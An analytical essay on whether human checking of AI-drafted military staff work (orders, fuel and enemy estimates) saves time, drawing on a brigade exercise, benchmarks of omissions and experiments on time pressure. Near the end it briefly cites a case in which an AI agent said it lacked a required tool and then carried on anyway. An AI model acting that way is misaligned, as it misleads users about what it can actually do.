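Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The mazes had this property, and so does a route across broken ground.

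Wei also lists tasks that are no easier to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but testing it takes years. The cost ratio is far below one for the sudoku, about one for the sum and far above one for the diet.

Wei is less convincing when he writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. A product may seem easy to check because the reviewer has checked only its most visible part.

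*GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), measured something close to the ratio of checking time to writing time for office work. Its 220 tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates, and experts needed about 109 minutes to assess an AI's version, a ratio of 0.27. GPT-5 produced its versions roughly 90 times faster than a person. But if an expert reviewed each one and redid the task whenever the AI's work was worse than a professional's, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Newer models would do better, but even if every draft passed, the process would be less than four times as fast because each review would still take 109 minutes. The study didn't measure how many errors the experts missed.

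### The brigade at Fort Polk

The brigade that Colonel Bell took to Fort Polk in April 2026 used language models for much of its drafting. Three captains on the staff describe the results in their Modern War Institute article, and Bell adds details in the transcript published by Wright.

The captains consider turning a spoken plan into a draft order the most important use. Twelve hours into planning a defence, the plans officer stood at the map and described the plan for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed what they said, and an AI tool rearranged it into the format of an Army operations order. The staff had a first draft 30 minutes later.

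The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. Army staffs are supposed to use only a third of the available planning time and leave the rest to the units below them. An order that takes 23 hours to write meets that rule if there are at least 69 hours before the operation.

The staff also used AI to:

- extract tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, which let the brigade send its battalions an early warning order within an hour (Bell says under half an hour)
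- draft the mission analysis, in which a staff works out what it has to do and under what limits
- draft timelines and other planning documents once the officers had settled the plan
- ask awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery support if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early

Besides the courses of action, officers kept for themselves the commander's intent (the purpose of the operation and the result the commander wants), decisions about risk and permission to fire, and the signing of orders. Bell put AI on the staff "where we could control it", according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026). The captains base these limits on the commander's responsibility, not on how much effort checking takes, but most of the work they gave to the AI was also fairly easy to check.

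Bell says the faster drafting gave the staff a little over four hours on average for war-gaming. The order for the defence came out 72 hours ahead, whereas brigades at Fort Polk normally publish theirs at about the time the enemy's scouts set out. The defence held, but the brigade also had more than 500 drones and new electronic warfare equipment, so its success is weak evidence about the AI.

#### The errors that the staff caught

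The captains report that, besides miscalculating some travel times, the AI got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to control movement), and invented control measures that weren't in the original order. They warn that any of these could have led to soldiers firing on their own side or units failing to meet. They credit the section chiefs, who refused to treat the AI's output as validated.

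All of these errors are fairly easy to find. A reviewer can compare a unit's name with the list of units, look at the phase lines on a map, search the division's order for a control measure, and divide a distance by a speed. The errors are also all incorrect statements, and the captains don't mention any omissions. It seems more likely that the staff mostly found the errors that were easy to find than that the drafts left out nothing important.

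The exercise can't settle this because the evidence is participants' accounts, with no comparison group or count of missed errors. The captains say AI extraction was less error-prone than scanning the division's order by hand, but they don't give an error rate for either method.

The staff would have found it very hard to check all of the AI's work on drone reports. Drones generated more than 25,000 reports in ten days, and Bell says AI processed all of them. Spending one minute checking each would have taken nearly 42 hours of staff time a day. The staff could have checked a sample, but neither account describes how it did so.

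### Eight products compared

The table ranks eight products by cost ratio. The times are illustrative guesses in minutes, including those for the logistics estimate, which come from the earlier example.

| Product | Write by hand | Check | Ratio | Noticing an error | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order formatted from a transcript | 300 | 40 | 0.13 | Easy for the officer who spoke | A battalion goes to the wrong place |
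| Questions to test a plan | 30 | 5 | 0.17 | Easy | A few wasted minutes |
| Timeline updated after a change of plan | 60 | 15 | 0.25 | Fairly easy with the new plan open | Units arrive at different times |
| Terrain estimate, with map data | 120 | 40 | 0.33 | Easy on a map, hard from the text | Vehicles get stuck |
| Logistics estimate that shows its working | 90 | 68 | 0.76 | Easy for sums, hard for inputs | The attack runs out of fuel |
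| List of tasks from the division's order | 120 | 100 | 0.83 | Easy for a wrong task, hard for a missing one | Nobody does something the division is counting on |
| Enemy estimate, with access to every report | 240 | 220 | 0.92 | Hard | The brigade prepares for the wrong attack |
| Recommended course of action | 480 | 480 or more | 1 or more | Very hard | The mission fails |

The formatted order comes first because the officers spent hours developing the plan before the AI wrote anything, so the plans officer already knows what the draft should say. Doctors do something similar when they correct notes of their own consultations. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. An officer who wasn't at the planning session would have to read the transcript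 first, and would catch fewer mistakes.

Of these products, a recommended course of action saves the least work when staff check it instead of writing it, because recommending one plan as the best means judging it better than all the others. To check that judgment properly, the staff would have to develop some of the other plans and compare them, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to save.

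Models may also improve more slowly at the products near the bottom. Wei argues that an AI is easier to train on a task if a computer can score many attempts quickly and reliably. There is no quick way to score a course of action, since even a real battle tests only one plan.

The ratios are also a reliable guide only if the AI writes no more than the staff needs. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise with 61 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College, in which an AI played the headquarters above them. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but the AI's averaged 20. If each page takes 20 minutes to write and five to check, the ratio is 0.25 at any length. But checking 20 pages takes 100 minutes and writing three takes 60, so a staff that needs only three pages would save 40 minutes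 by writing them itself.

### The cost of finding an omission

The list of tasks seems to belong near the top of the table. A division's order assigns the brigade some tasks explicitly, and the brigade's staff has to infer others. In an example from Park and colleagues, a unit that has to seize an objective must also secure the route to it.

Suppose a model extracts 30 tasks from a 50-page order and cites a paragraph for each. A reviewer can look up each citation in half a minute, so checking the list takes 15 minutes. Making the list by hand would take 120 minutes, so the ratio of checking time to writing time seems to be about 0.13.

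But suppose page 41 tells the brigade to guard a bridge until another unit arrives, and the model leaves this out. All 30 citations are still correct. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. To find the missing task, the reviewer has to reread the order, which takes 100 minutes at two minutes a page. Making the list by hand would have taken the same 100 minutes of reading and another 20 of writing, so the AI has saved only 20 minutes.

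Rereading may still be worthwhile. If there is a 30% chance that the list lacks an important task, and rereading finds the omission half the time, then spending 100 minutes on it saves time on average when the omission would cause a delay of more than 100 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5), or about 670 minutes. An unguarded bridge could easily delay a brigade by more than 11 hours.

#### How often AI drafts leave things out

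*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the same kind of work the brigade gave its AI. Each model read the documents for ten invented crises and wrote a brief on each. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements for the briefs, and the best model met 62% of them.

When the 16 main models failed to make a required point, they left it out entirely at least 60% of the time. Less than 2% of these failures were incorrect or unsupported statements, and a keyword search couldn't classify 28%. The models met only 42% of the requirements on tasks, compared with 72% of those on constraints. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 cited a passage that names seven partner governments three times, but wrote only "willing regional partners". A reviewer who checked the citations would have approved the brief, but the staff wouldn't have known which embassies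 to call.

A 3,000-word limit caused some of these omissions, since most of the models scored higher without it. The test also had no briefs written by people, so a human staff might leave out just as much. Wrong statements were more common than the 2% figure, which excludes certain serious mistakes that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted separately, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The models averaged three to five of these per brief.

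Medical studies also find many omissions, though omissions don't always far outnumber other errors. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five unsupported statements in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. In another, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

It is less clear whether people are worse at noticing omissions than other errors. *For the record* suggests that they may be, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. However, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Even if officers notice both equally well once they have the source open, finding an omission still requires reading much more of it.

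#### Using another model to look for omissions

A staff could have a second model do the rereading, but current methods miss most omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models score pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, showing them one note at a time. The models gave the flawed note a lower score 79 to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

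The models did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. It might be useful as an extra check, but a reviewer who relied on it would miss nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes.

Models also catch wrong entries in a list more reliably than they fill in missing ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three older models reviewed lists of words and caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries. The two smaller models restored only 10 to 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already complete, and an officer would have to check those too.

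### Why the ratio belongs to claims

The list of tasks has a ratio of about 0.13 for the claim that its 30 tasks are correct, but 0.83 for the claim that none are missing. Similarly, the logistics estimate has a ratio of 0.2 for its arithmetic and 1 for its inputs. Even a recommended course of action contains claims that take little effort to check, such as the number of battalions it needs.

A single ratio of checking time to writing time can be misleading for a whole document. Suppose an order takes 300 minutes to write and contains 40 claims. A reviewer can check 38 of them in half a minute each, but the other two take an hour each. The full check takes 139 minutes, for a ratio of 0.46, which describes neither group of claims well. A reviewer who starts with the 38 quick claims finishes them in 19 minutes, which covers 95% of the claims but only 14% of the checking time.

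A rule that lets AI draft orders but not courses of action doesn't separate the products that take less work to check than to write from those that don't, either. An order drafted from a transcript mostly repeats what the plans officer said, and that officer can check those parts quickly. But if the model also worked out a travel time, someone has to measure the route and find out how muddy it is.

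## How time pressure decides which claims get checked

An order with 38 quick claims and two slow ones takes 139 minutes to check in full. A brigade staff may not have that long, because it shares the time before an operation with every unit below it.

### The planning clock

Armies divide the time before a deadline by the one-third/two-thirds rule, which Hajek describes in *1/3*. Leaders use a third of it to plan and leave the rest to their subordinates, and each level applies the same rule to the time it receives. If a division's order reaches a brigade 72 hours before an attack, the brigade has 24 hours to plan and leaves 48 to its battalions, which have 16 hours for their own planning.

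| Level | Planning time if everyone keeps to the rule | If the brigade takes six extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 24 hours | 30 hours |
| Battalion | 16 hours | 14 hours |
| Company | 10.7 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Platoon | 7.1 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Left for everything else | 14.2 hours | 12.4 hours |

Each extra hour the brigade spends checking takes 20 minutes of planning time from the battalions, about 13 from the companies and 9 from the platoons. The other 18 minutes come out of soldiers' time for rehearsing, loading their vehicles and sleeping.

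With only 12 hours' notice, the brigade gets four hours of planning time and a platoon gets about 70 minutes. This is realistic, since the U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025) describes small units planning in one to two hours after a change of orders, short of sleep and with incomplete information about the enemy. A 139-minute check of one document would use more than half of the brigade's four hours.

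Staffs can soften the rule by sending information early so that subordinate units can plan in parallel. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) recommends shortcuts in the planning process partly for this reason. But parallel planning also spreads errors early. If an early order contains a wrong travel time, the battalions may have built their timelines around it before a reviewer at brigade checks it.

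Time given to subordinates still contributes to checking, though, because they find mistakes too. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls a rehearsal in Germany for a night attack that required four companies to take the same route into a town. At the end, a company commander, who would have to carry out the plan, asked which company would go first. The battalion's senior officers realized they had missed this and quickly worked out an answer. However, if a wrong fuel figure is discovered only at the rehearsal, it may be too late to send more trucks.

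### When skipping a check makes sense

By the cost formula, a check is worth doing when the time it takes, v, is less than pq(L − d), where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, q is the chance that the check finds the error, and L − d is the time saved by catching it. A reviewer who is short of time needs a stricter test, because checking one claim leaves less time for the others. The natural measure is the expected saving per minute of checking, pq(L − d) ÷ v.

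The figures below are invented. They count only lost time, so a real staff would also have to consider casualties.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Chance a check finds the error | Minutes saved by catching it | Minutes to check | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of cross-country driving | 25% | 80% | 700 | 10 | 140 | 14 |
| Number of tanks running | 30% | 90% | 600 | 20 | 162 | 8.1 |
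| Fuel rates | 5% | 100% | 280 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Fuel held by each company | 20% | 80% | 400 | 40 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Fuel held by the enemy | 40% | 5% | 2,000 | 30 | 40 | 1.3 |
| Format and paragraph numbers | 30% | 100% | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

A reviewer with at least 102 minutes should check everything except the format. With only 35 minutes, the best choice is to check the first three claims, which takes 32 minutes and provides three-quarters of the saving. This leaves out the companies' fuel, even though checking it would save more time than it takes. The claim about the enemy's fuel is the most likely to be wrong and would do the most damage if it were, but it ranks low because a reviewer who can't see the source will almost never find the mistake.

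The ranking can lead to a slightly worse choice when one check takes most of the time. A reviewer who followed it with 20 minutes available would check the driving hours, then the fuel rates and the format, because too little time would be left for the tanks. That would save 157, while checking only the tanks would save 162.

Splitting a big claim into parts may also help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that several small checks can sometimes keep both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections within set limits when a single check of the whole claim can't with the same total effort. Each small check has to be easy, because it gets less effort and adds another chance of a mistake. More checks also mean more false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects a sound claim 2% of the time, a draft with 20 sound claims will pass every check only about 67% of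 the time. The paper doesn't measure the error rates of human reviewers.

People already seem to do a rough version of this ranking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they based the decision on how much harm an error could do. One participant was more likely to check when the answer mattered more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed illogical. Those criteria are sensible, but a fluent wrong answer usually doesn't seem illogical, and people don't always do what they tell researchers they do.

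Another rational response is to stop using the tool. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped asking language models to find research papers because weeding out the invented ones took at least as long as finding real ones without the models. An officer could reasonably make the same decision about AI-generated estimates of the enemy.

### When the reviewer's best choice is bad for the brigade

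The ranking above is based on the brigade's losses. A reviewer who considers only the consequences for themselves would rank the claims differently. The difference matters more under time pressure because the reviewer has to leave some claims unchecked.

Suppose that when people trace a mistake to the reviewer, the consequences are as bad for the reviewer as 20 minutes of unpleasant explaining. Checking the number of tanks takes 20 minutes and has an expected personal benefit of 0.3 × 0.9 × 20, or 5.4 minutes. Checking the format takes five minutes and has a benefit of six minutes. The reviewer would therefore fix the paragraph numbers and not check the tank count. In practice the gap may be even wider, since the commander will see a misnumbered paragraph at the briefing, while a wrong tank count may emerge a day later among a dozen other problems.

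A reviewer who is afraid of blame may check far too much, which leaves the platoons less time to plan. Subordinates bear most of the harm from both the errors that get through and the hours spent looking for them, and they aren't present when the reviewer decides what to do next.

#### Twenty claims, 15 of them easy

Even a conscientious reviewer can go wrong by checking the easy claims first. Suppose a draft contains 20 claims. Fifteen are easy to check, such as unit names and sums, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The other five are hard to check, such as how many tanks will be running tomorrow, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong.

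The reviewer checks the 15 easy claims perfectly and runs out of time before reaching the five hard ones. The chance that all 15 easy claims are right is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so the reviewer will usually find nothing wrong. The chance that all five hard claims are right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the draft still has about an 83% chance of containing at least one error.

On average the draft has 1.8 errors, 0.3 among the easy claims and 1.5 among the hard ones. The reviewer has checked only the easy claims, which are 75% of the total, and can expect to find 17% of the errors. Reporting that they checked three-quarters of the draft and found it clean would be honest but very misleading.

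This calculation treats the errors as independent. If all five hard claims came from one report, they would be right or wrong together. The chance of any error would then be only 30%, but an error would mean all five claims were wrong.

Starting with the easy claims is sometimes reasonable. If each takes a minute to check, the reviewer finds 0.02 errors per minute. If all errors do equal harm, checking a hard claim is a better use of time only if it takes less than 15 minutes. If an error in a hard claim does ten times as much harm, that limit rises to 150 minutes.

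The greater danger is that the reviewer will underestimate the error rate of hard claims. After ten such drafts, the reviewer has checked 150 claims and found about three errors, which suggests that the model is right 98% of the time. But about 15 errors have gone through in the hard claims, which weren't checked. If the reviewer assumes that hard claims also have a 2% error rate, then in the earlier example (q of 90%, and 240 minutes saved by catching an error) a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than 4.3 minutes. At the true rate of 30%, the limit is about 65 minutes. Skipping the hard claims therefore seems rational to the reviewer, who won't find the errors that would show otherwise.

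Checking one randomly chosen hard claim in each draft would break this cycle. Over ten drafts, the reviewer would have a 97% chance of picking at least one wrong claim, and would probably pick about three. Ten checks are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but three errors would be strong evidence that it is above 2%.

There is no good measurement of how often reviewers under time pressure favor claims that are quick to check, but two findings are consistent with this behavior. Nearly all the errors that the brigade at Fort Polk reported catching were easy to catch. CSIRO found that people with rationales did worst on lists and summaries, which also take the longest to check.

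### Experiments with a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short explanation that was easy to verify. Some participants saw this advice before deciding, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and some got a random mix that included cases with no advice. Others worked without the AI throughout.

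In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. About half of them saw two clocks. One counted down the session, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien and turned orange, then red. Nothing happened if they went over. Overreliance here includes accepting an inferior medicine, which earned half a point.

| AI advice | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer |
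|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random mix | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| None | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

People under pressure accepted much more bad advice when they saw it first, even though the explanation was easy to check, and the increase from 41% to 59% was statistically significant. Yet their average score fell by only 0.03, and they worked almost twice as fast. Trading a slightly lower score for speed makes sense when the queue of aliens is endless, but less so for a brigade, which has one attack to plan and gains nothing from finishing 15 more estimates.

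An earlier experiment with 159 people used the same puzzles but switched the timer on and off every five minutes. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant. It was probably small because people kept working quickly after the timer was switched off.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI that was very accurate on about half of the images. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

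The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm done by the time limit. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. The time limit didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts relied on the AI's advice more when their time was limited, a statistically significant difference.

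If every expert judged every image, 7% comes to about 39 reversals, split between images with and without a time limit. That is too few to rule out a moderate effect of the time limit on how often reversals happen. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which is mildly encouraging for staffs with experienced reviewers.

Time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on automation, and Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment showing each effect. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they stuck with their first answer. A hurried reviewer who starts from an AI's draft is in the opposite position, because the answer they already have is the AI's.

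### Officers outside their own field

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in its 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model in four of them. Drawing on surveys and usage data, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used the model most during mission analysis, early in the process, and more when working outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer told them he was much more eager to use it when he was assigned as a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and felt little need for the model. When they did consult it, they often learned nothing new from it.

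This is understandable, because the model saves the most work for someone who doesn't know how to do the task. But that person is also slower at checking the result and misses more errors. Suppose a logistics officer and an artillery officer get the same draft, which has a 20% chance of containing an error that would waste 300 minutes. The logistics officer's figures come from the original example. The artillery officer would need 150 minutes to do the task alone, with a 25% chance of a mistake, or 40 minutes to check the draft, with a 40% chance of catching an error if there is one.

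| Strategy | Average cost for the logistics officer | Average cost for the artillery officer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the draft unread | 60 | 60 |
| Do the task alone | 75 | 225 |
| Check the draft | 26.8 | 88 |

The logistics officer should check the draft. The artillery officer has the most reason to use the model but does best by accepting the draft unread. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* gives weak support for this pattern. Its participants rarely explained why they didn't verify answers, but the usual reason seemed to be that they didn't know enough about the subject.

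The students may have had good reason to check so little. Chapa and Cantu argue that language models are better at general knowledge than at specialist questions, and a newcomer to logistics mostly asks basic ones. The model's error rate on those questions may have been well below 20%. If it was 2%, accepting the answers unread would have lost the students six minutes on average, and few checks would have been worth the time. The article gives no error count, so we can't tell whether the rate was that low. It also describes only a few students, who used models from two years ago. Those who kept using the tool in later steps, when most had stopped, rated its answers more highly.

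An officer can also move from a basic question to a hard one without noticing. A textbook can explain how a fuel estimate works, but the amount of fuel a particular battalion needs tomorrow depends on the route and the number of working tanks, and an artillery officer may not know to ask about either.

### The Washington hearing

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They were concerned that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. They probably spoke at the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced for that afternoon in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission's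 witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. They included Joe Chapa, who probably also co-wrote the article on the Marine exercises.

The hearing concerned targeting, so it is only indirect evidence about staff estimates. An officer approving a strike may have only minutes to decide and can't undo the strike, while a staff can often correct an estimate before anyone moves. The witnesses also gave their judgement, not experimental results on how quickly people can check AI output. Still, a bad estimate can also kill people, though more slowly, and officers in both roles can approve something they haven't had time to verify.

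Some members of Congress want to require certain checks by law instead of leaving the choice to the reviewer. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years after it became law. Missile defence would be exempt, presumably because there is too little time to consult another source. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill is closer to staff work because it would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

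A duty to check would give reviewers a personal incentive to verify claims, since they would face consequences for skipping the tank count. But it would not give them more time. A staff that had four hours to confirm every figure with a second source would probably confirm the easy ones properly and, for the hard ones, just ask someone whether they looked right.

### Whether faster drafting pays for the checking

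Supporters of AI drafting can reply that the tool also frees the time needed to check its work, and the arithmetic supports them. If writing an order and its estimates by hand took ten of the brigade's 24 hours, and a model cuts that to one, the staff gains nine hours. At a cost ratio of 0.3, a full check takes three of those hours, so the brigade would still finish six hours earlier than it would by hand.

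The weak point is the assumption that the staff will spend the time on checking. They could also use it for war-gaming, rehearsals or sleep, or give it to the battalions, which have a good claim under the one-third/two-thirds rule to any hour the brigade doesn't need. The brigade at Fort Polk spent about four of its hours on war-gaming. War-gaming can reveal that a plan needs more fuel than the brigade has, but only if the fuel figures are right. Commanders who have seen one order arrive in half the time may also come to expect every order that quickly.

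No published study seems to have recorded how a real staff spent the hours that AI saved. The nearest evidence is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), in which 393 people played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision. Different groups could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how far to trust them, and lost points for invented information, repetition and writing errors.

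With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start averaged 3.80 points and those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better than those who started with the chatbot. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of those who started alone but only modestly improved the essays of those who started with the chatbot. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

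A staff that drafts with AI and then has hours to spare is in a similar position to the participants who had 30 minutes and a chatbot from the start, and those participants used the extra time poorly. The comparison is loose because they were writing, not reviewing, and there may have been few errors to catch, since the researchers never saw the chatbot misquote a document in their own tests. But the alien experiment also suggests that people who have learned to hurry don't slow down just because the time limit is removed. A commander who wants the staff to spend three of the nine hours checking will probably have to put those hours on the planning timeline, with a start time and a named person, as staffs already do for the rehearsal.

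## Drafting estimates so that they are cheaper to check

Checking time goes further when a draft shows the reviewer what to look up. Suppose a model writes this paragraph about the tank battalion in the fuel example:

"The battalion starts the attack with 44,000 gallons of fuel, enough for about 49 hours. Five tanker loads will let it continue for the full 72, so fuel does not limit the plan."

The model could instead set out the same content as a record, with a label on every claim:

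| Type | Claim | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The vehicles hold 24,000 gallons and the fuel trucks 20,000 | The lines from the companies' LOGSTATs, dated 0600 today |
| Fact | A tank burns 56.6 gallons an hour cross-country (with a row for each other rate) | The entry in the rate table, and the table's year |
| Calculation | The battalion burns 21,503 gallons a day | The inputs and multiplications, run by software |
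| Calculation | 44,000 gallons plus 25,000 from tankers will last 77 hours | The inputs and formula, run by software |
| Assumption | The vehicles drive cross-country for six hours a day | The fuel falls short above 6.9 hours |
| Assumption | All five tankers arrive | The fuel falls short if one doesn't |
| Assumption | The battalion still has this morning's fuel when it attacks | The fuel falls short below about 39,500 gallons |
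| Judgement | A margin of five hours is enough | The name of the officer who has to decide |

The limits in the assumption rows come from simple arithmetic. With the tankers, the battalion has 69,000 gallons for three days, or 23,000 a day, which is about 1,500 more than it expects to burn daily. Each hour of driving cross-country instead of idling burns an extra 1,640 gallons, so 55 more minutes of driving a day would use up the margin. Readers could not tell from the original paragraph that the margin was this small.

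Each limit holds only if everything else in the record is right. Suppose the vehicles drive cross-country for 6.5 hours a day and the battalion starts with 41,500 gallons. Neither figure crosses its own limit, but together they leave the battalion about 470 gallons short. Software should therefore also test a few combinations of unfavorable values.

### What the reviewer checks now

The reviewer compares the fuel figures with the LOGSTAT lines, checks the year of the rate table, and asks the operations section whether the vehicles might drive cross-country for more than 6.9 hours a day. That question is easier to answer than one asking for an exact number of hours.

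The reviewer can probably skip the call to the maintenance section. The draft assumes that all 28 of the battalion's tanks are running, so a lower count would only make the fuel last longer. But if eight tanks are broken and crews can use the fuel inside them, the battalion needs two tanker loads instead of five, and without the call three tankers would make a dangerous, unnecessary trip.

In the earlier example with invented times, a reviewer took 68 minutes to check a draft that showed its working, including 60 for the inputs. With the record, the reviewer might spend one minute on the arithmetic, two on the rates, and 40 on the inputs, because a 20-minute call to maintenance is no longer needed. Reading the extra fields adds five minutes, for a total of 48, which lowers the cost ratio from 0.76 to 0.53. Both drafts would also need a call about the tankers. Most of the saving comes from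 knowing that the maintenance call can be skipped, and very little from the tidier layout.

### Finding the assumptions

The record is useful only if it includes the assumptions that matter. Intelligence analysts look for these with an exercise called a key assumptions check. They write down their main conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including anything unstated. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what could make it false. They then focus on the assumptions that would overturn the conclusion if wrong. The exercise is common in intelligence work but seems to have had little experimental testing.

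Stating how wrong a claim would have to be to change the conclusion can help even when a reviewer can't verify the claim. In the enemy estimate, the two battalions could attack after 12 hours if they took five to prepare. If the brigade needs 11 hours to get ready for them, it will be ready in time as long as they take at least four hours to prepare. The reviewer can then look through the reports on last year's two exercises for any sign that a battalion was ready in less than four hours.

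A model can draft the list of assumptions, but models are poor at detecting what a list leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a safer way to check a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before talking to the model, the organiser writes out every requirement for the schedule, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. The organiser then checks the model's answers against fixed records, so nothing the model writes can change what the organiser checks. A logistics section could likewise keep a standing list for fuel estimates, covering whether the stock includes fuel inside the vehicles, how much to hold in reserve and whether the total includes the battalion's own trucks.

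### Asking before drafting

A correct calculation is no use if the model misunderstood the question. *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes an airlift planning system that is meant to prevent such misunderstandings. A language model turns a request into a structured goal, and separate planning software works out how to meet it. If the system isn't confident it has understood the goal, it asks a question first, such as whether to minimise cost or time.

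The team tested only the first step, deciding whether a request was asking for information, a change to the database or a plan. GPT-4o-mini got 73% right without extra training. After training on 100 examples chosen with the system's confidence scores, it got 96% right and did better than much larger models. Sorting requests into three types is far easier than understanding everything a commander wants, though, and the experiment didn't test whether the resulting plans were correct. Still, a reviewer can confirm in seconds that "fuel for 72 hours, with resupply, keeping no reserve" is the right question, but would struggle to do so from a finished paragraph.

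*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group of students at the Command and General Staff College who gave a model similar instructions in plain English. The students were playing the staff of I Corps, a headquarters that commands several divisions, and had no intelligence officer. They used Claude to help decide which of five courses of action the enemy was following. They told Claude to ask for anything they hadn't provided, such as the size of the unit and the commander's main questions about the enemy, before building a plan for collecting intelligence. They also told it to cite the exercise documents and to stop and ask if information was missing or contradictory.

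The students entered 40 updates from the exercise, one at a time. Claude's final report gave a 60–65% chance to one course of action and 30–35% to another, and listed the evidence for each separately. This layout made at least one disagreement easier to find than it would have been in a single paragraph with a single conclusion. The students gave more weight to the enemy's bridging equipment than Claude did, and they kept its assessment running as a contrary view.

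The article doesn't report how long the work took, how many errors anyone found or which course of action the enemy was actually following. Noll and McConnell also place a lot of trust in the instructions, which they present as a way to free the model from hallucination, but a model doesn't always stop when it should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one that correctly told the user it lacked a required tool for counting words, then continued with the later steps anyway.

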